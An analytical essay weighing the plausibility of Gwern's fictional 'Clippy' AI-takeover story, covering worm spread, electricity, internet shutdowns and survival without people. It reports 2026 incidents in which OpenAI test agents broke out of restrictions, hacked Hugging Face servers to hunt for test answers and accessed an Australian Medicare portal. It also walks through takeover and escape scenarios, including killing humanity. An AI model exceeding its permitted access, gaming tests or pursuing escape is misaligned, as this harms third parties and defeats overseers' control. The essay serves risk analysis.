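A mid-range graphics card at full load uses about 200 watts, so a billion of them would use 200 gigawatts, or about 6% of the world's electricity. Gwern says the cost of electricity is irrelevant to Clippy, but power plants would still have to generate that much power. Continental Europe's grid keeps only about 3 gigawatts in immediate reserve for sudden changes in supply or demand, so Clippy would have to increase its use gradually or risk causing blackouts that would cut it off.

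Security companies also run decoy computers all over the internet, and a worm that tries every address would hit them in its first few minutes. In practice, nobody could hide an infection like this one, and Gwern doesn't claim otherwise. The worm goes out on Sunday and the shutdown begins on Thursday, so the plot requires people to take about four days to understand what they have found and act on it.

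Defenders have a mixed record of stopping worms. Network operators started blocking Slammer within hours. WannaCry, a worm that held people's files to ransom, broke out in May 2017, and a British researcher halted most of its spread the same day by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. But hundreds of thousands of computers still had Conficker a decade after it appeared, even though Microsoft had issued a fix beforehand, the industry had formed a group to fight it, and Microsoft had offered a $250,000 reward for help catching its makers. This fits Gwern's remark that old worms never vanish, because there is always an infected machine somewhere.

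Clippy would need far fewer machines for most of the plot. Ten million home computers with suitable cards, about as many as Conficker infected, could hold nearly 5,000 copies of it and would use only 2 gigawatts. Clippy needs a billion machines to train its successor in a week. Ten million machines would take almost a year to do the work that half a billion do in seven days, and Clippy would have to evade the people hunting it for all that time.

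### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents acted outside their permitted limits for much longer than four days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was training and testing models that it didn't intend to release, and had tried to keep them off the internet. An agent first got online on 26 May. In July, during tests of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test questions. Most of the agents already had the correct answers, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

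According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. They were not especially careful, and Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions they took between 9 and 13 July failed.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate real threats from routine activity. The agents first ran code on the company's servers on Saturday 11 July and spread through its internal systems over the weekend. Clippy also releases its worm on a weekend, on a Sunday. After the intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

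Hugging Face closed the openings, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but it couldn't tell whose AI had attacked it. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had been breaking into OpenAI's own systems for six days. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and traced the attack on Hugging Face to these agents on 20 July. It also locked away the weights of the model chiefly responsible.

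There had been earlier warnings. Axios reports that an internal team had seen agents getting online in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the agents' unauthorised communications, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July agents caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the affected system. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. The alert that led to a full investigation came 54 days after the first unauthorised access.

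This is good evidence for Gwern's view of how people respond. In the story, Clippy delays the investigators by getting them fired and starting quarrels. At OpenAI, the delay happened without sabotage. Several people each saw part of the problem, and OpenAI says that what the first team had seen in May wasn't apparent to the leaders handling the incident in July. Once somebody connected the parts, the company acted within a day, about as quickly as people do in the story between Wednesday and Thursday.

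Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* objected to claims that an AI had heroically defended Hugging Face. It said the attackers had got everything they wanted and left, and the company had then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to work out what had happened. The dates fit this account, since the attack ended around the day Hugging Face could have begun to respond. But the account leaves out the monitoring system that raised the alarm.

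Another commentator, Zvi Mowshowitz, wrote that everything had happened "far too fast for a human-driven response". I doubt that, because the agents spent days inside Hugging Face and weeks going in and out of OpenAI's restrictions. People had time to respond, but they didn't understand what they were looking at. Reading the logs by hand would have been too slow, though. Hugging Face used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days.

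The incident is weaker evidence about Clippy's spread. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents copied their own weights. They ran on OpenAI's chips and sent commands elsewhere, so they never had to run in 2,100 pieces, and OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. Clippy escapes that kind of control with its first theft. The incident also involved only 41 servers, far fewer than the billion machines in the story.

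An OpenAI agent had also broken into an Australian government portal in June. The portal holds statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and the agent reached both public and non-public files, Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Officials were furious that OpenAI took months to tell them, according to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show the government was slow as well.

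The break-in did much less harm than the one at Hugging Face, but it stayed out of public view for longer. An escaped AI has no company behind it that will eventually disclose an intrusion, so the owners of hijacked machines would have to discover it themselves or hear about it from a stranger who had.

### Switching everything off

PoignardAzur thought people could shut down the internet's exchanges and data centres within minutes. He accepted that this would be "incredibly costly" and that people would suspect a president who ordered it just after Clippy had leaked compromising files about him. Gwern's counterexamples were Russia's unfinished off switch and Ukraine, whose internet had kept working through an invasion.

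PoignardAzur answered that Russia wasn't trying as hard as it could. It had knocked out some mobile phone towers and regretted it, because its own troops needed them, and it didn't control the cities where the data centres were. This is a fair reply, because Ukraine shows how well a network survives when its operators want it to work, and in the story the operators would be the ones turning it off.

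Governments have shut down the internet in their own countries. Egypt cut off nearly all access in under an hour in January 2011 and kept it off for five days, and Iran did much the same in January 2026. Both could give orders to a small number of companies. A worldwide shutdown would involve nearly 200 governments and more than a thousand internet exchanges, and satellite links would remain. PoignardAzur wondered how hard it would be for one employee to shut down Amazon's main cloud region, in Virginia. In October 2025, a software fault there was enough to disrupt thousands of services for most of a day.

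A partial shutdown would hurt Clippy more than Gwern allows for. An AI spread over 2,100 home computers stops working when it loses the connections between them, unless it keeps spares. Clippy2 is more vulnerable because each copy needs two million machines, and "large chunks" of the internet disconnect on the day it starts up. The remaining cables and satellites would let small copies communicate, but they couldn't carry the traffic of a thousand Clippy2s. A copy inside one data centre would be much safer, as long as the data centre had power.

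The hard part of shutting down the internet is getting anyone to order it. OpenAI's staff looked at agents that were breaking the rules and decided not to stop one test, even though stopping it would have done the company very little harm. Shutting down the internet would cause a recession, and the person responsible would have to act before the danger was obvious. PoignardAzur is probably right that people could do it. Gwern's account of why they wouldn't do it in time is also believable, and the two never really argued about that.

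### Surviving without people

PoignardAzur also objected that, after winning, Clippy couldn't last long without people to run mines and power stations. Any robots that took over the work would need electricity too. Gwern answered that a computer needs far less electricity than "all of human civilization plus computers".

Gwern has the stronger argument about electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If everyone were dead, nearly all other demand would disappear, and a few large dams could supply what was left for as long as they kept running unattended. One copy of Clippy on 625 H100s would use less than half a megawatt, not counting cooling.

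Chips would also last longer than one might expect. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. That is equivalent to about 9% of the chips failing each year. If Clippy couldn't repair or replace any, then after ten years it would still have

0.91¹⁰ ≈ 39%

of its original stock. It wouldn't need a chip factory for a long time.

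Somebody still has to replace broken parts and keep the pumps, transformers and cooling systems working. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, but nearly all of them stay in one place and repeat one task. PoignardAzur expected Clippy to spend the first months racing to keep every link of its supply chain intact with robots built before the disaster. He added that a solar storm could destroy Clippy at any point in that period, although he thought one unlikely.

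Of the ways Clippy kills people in Gwern's story, plagues would leave its machines undamaged, but a nuclear war would destroy power lines, data centres and the cities around them. The more Clippy relied on missiles, the harder its own survival would become. An AI that cared only about its future reward would have good reason to keep people alive and working until it could do without them.

Clippy2 is manufacturing its own hardware before the story ends, and its self-copying nanomachines could presumably build whatever else it needed. If such machines are possible and Clippy2 can make the first ones, the race PoignardAzur describes never happens. But Gwern's replies don't explain how Clippy2 would make the first ones without factories. The reader who raised that question thought a patient AI could order the equipment it needed, so the objection is mainly to how quickly Clippy acts.

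Another reader, Dirichlet-to-Neumann, agreed that people who work with computers underestimate how hard it is to get things done in the physical world, but expected this to delay a takeover by only months or a few years. PoignardAzur ended up close to that view, conceding that Clippy might succeed in the long run, after years of rebuilding an economy "from rubble". Gwern had said there would be "plenty of time to solve that problem", which assumes that Clippy could keep its machines running in the meantime.
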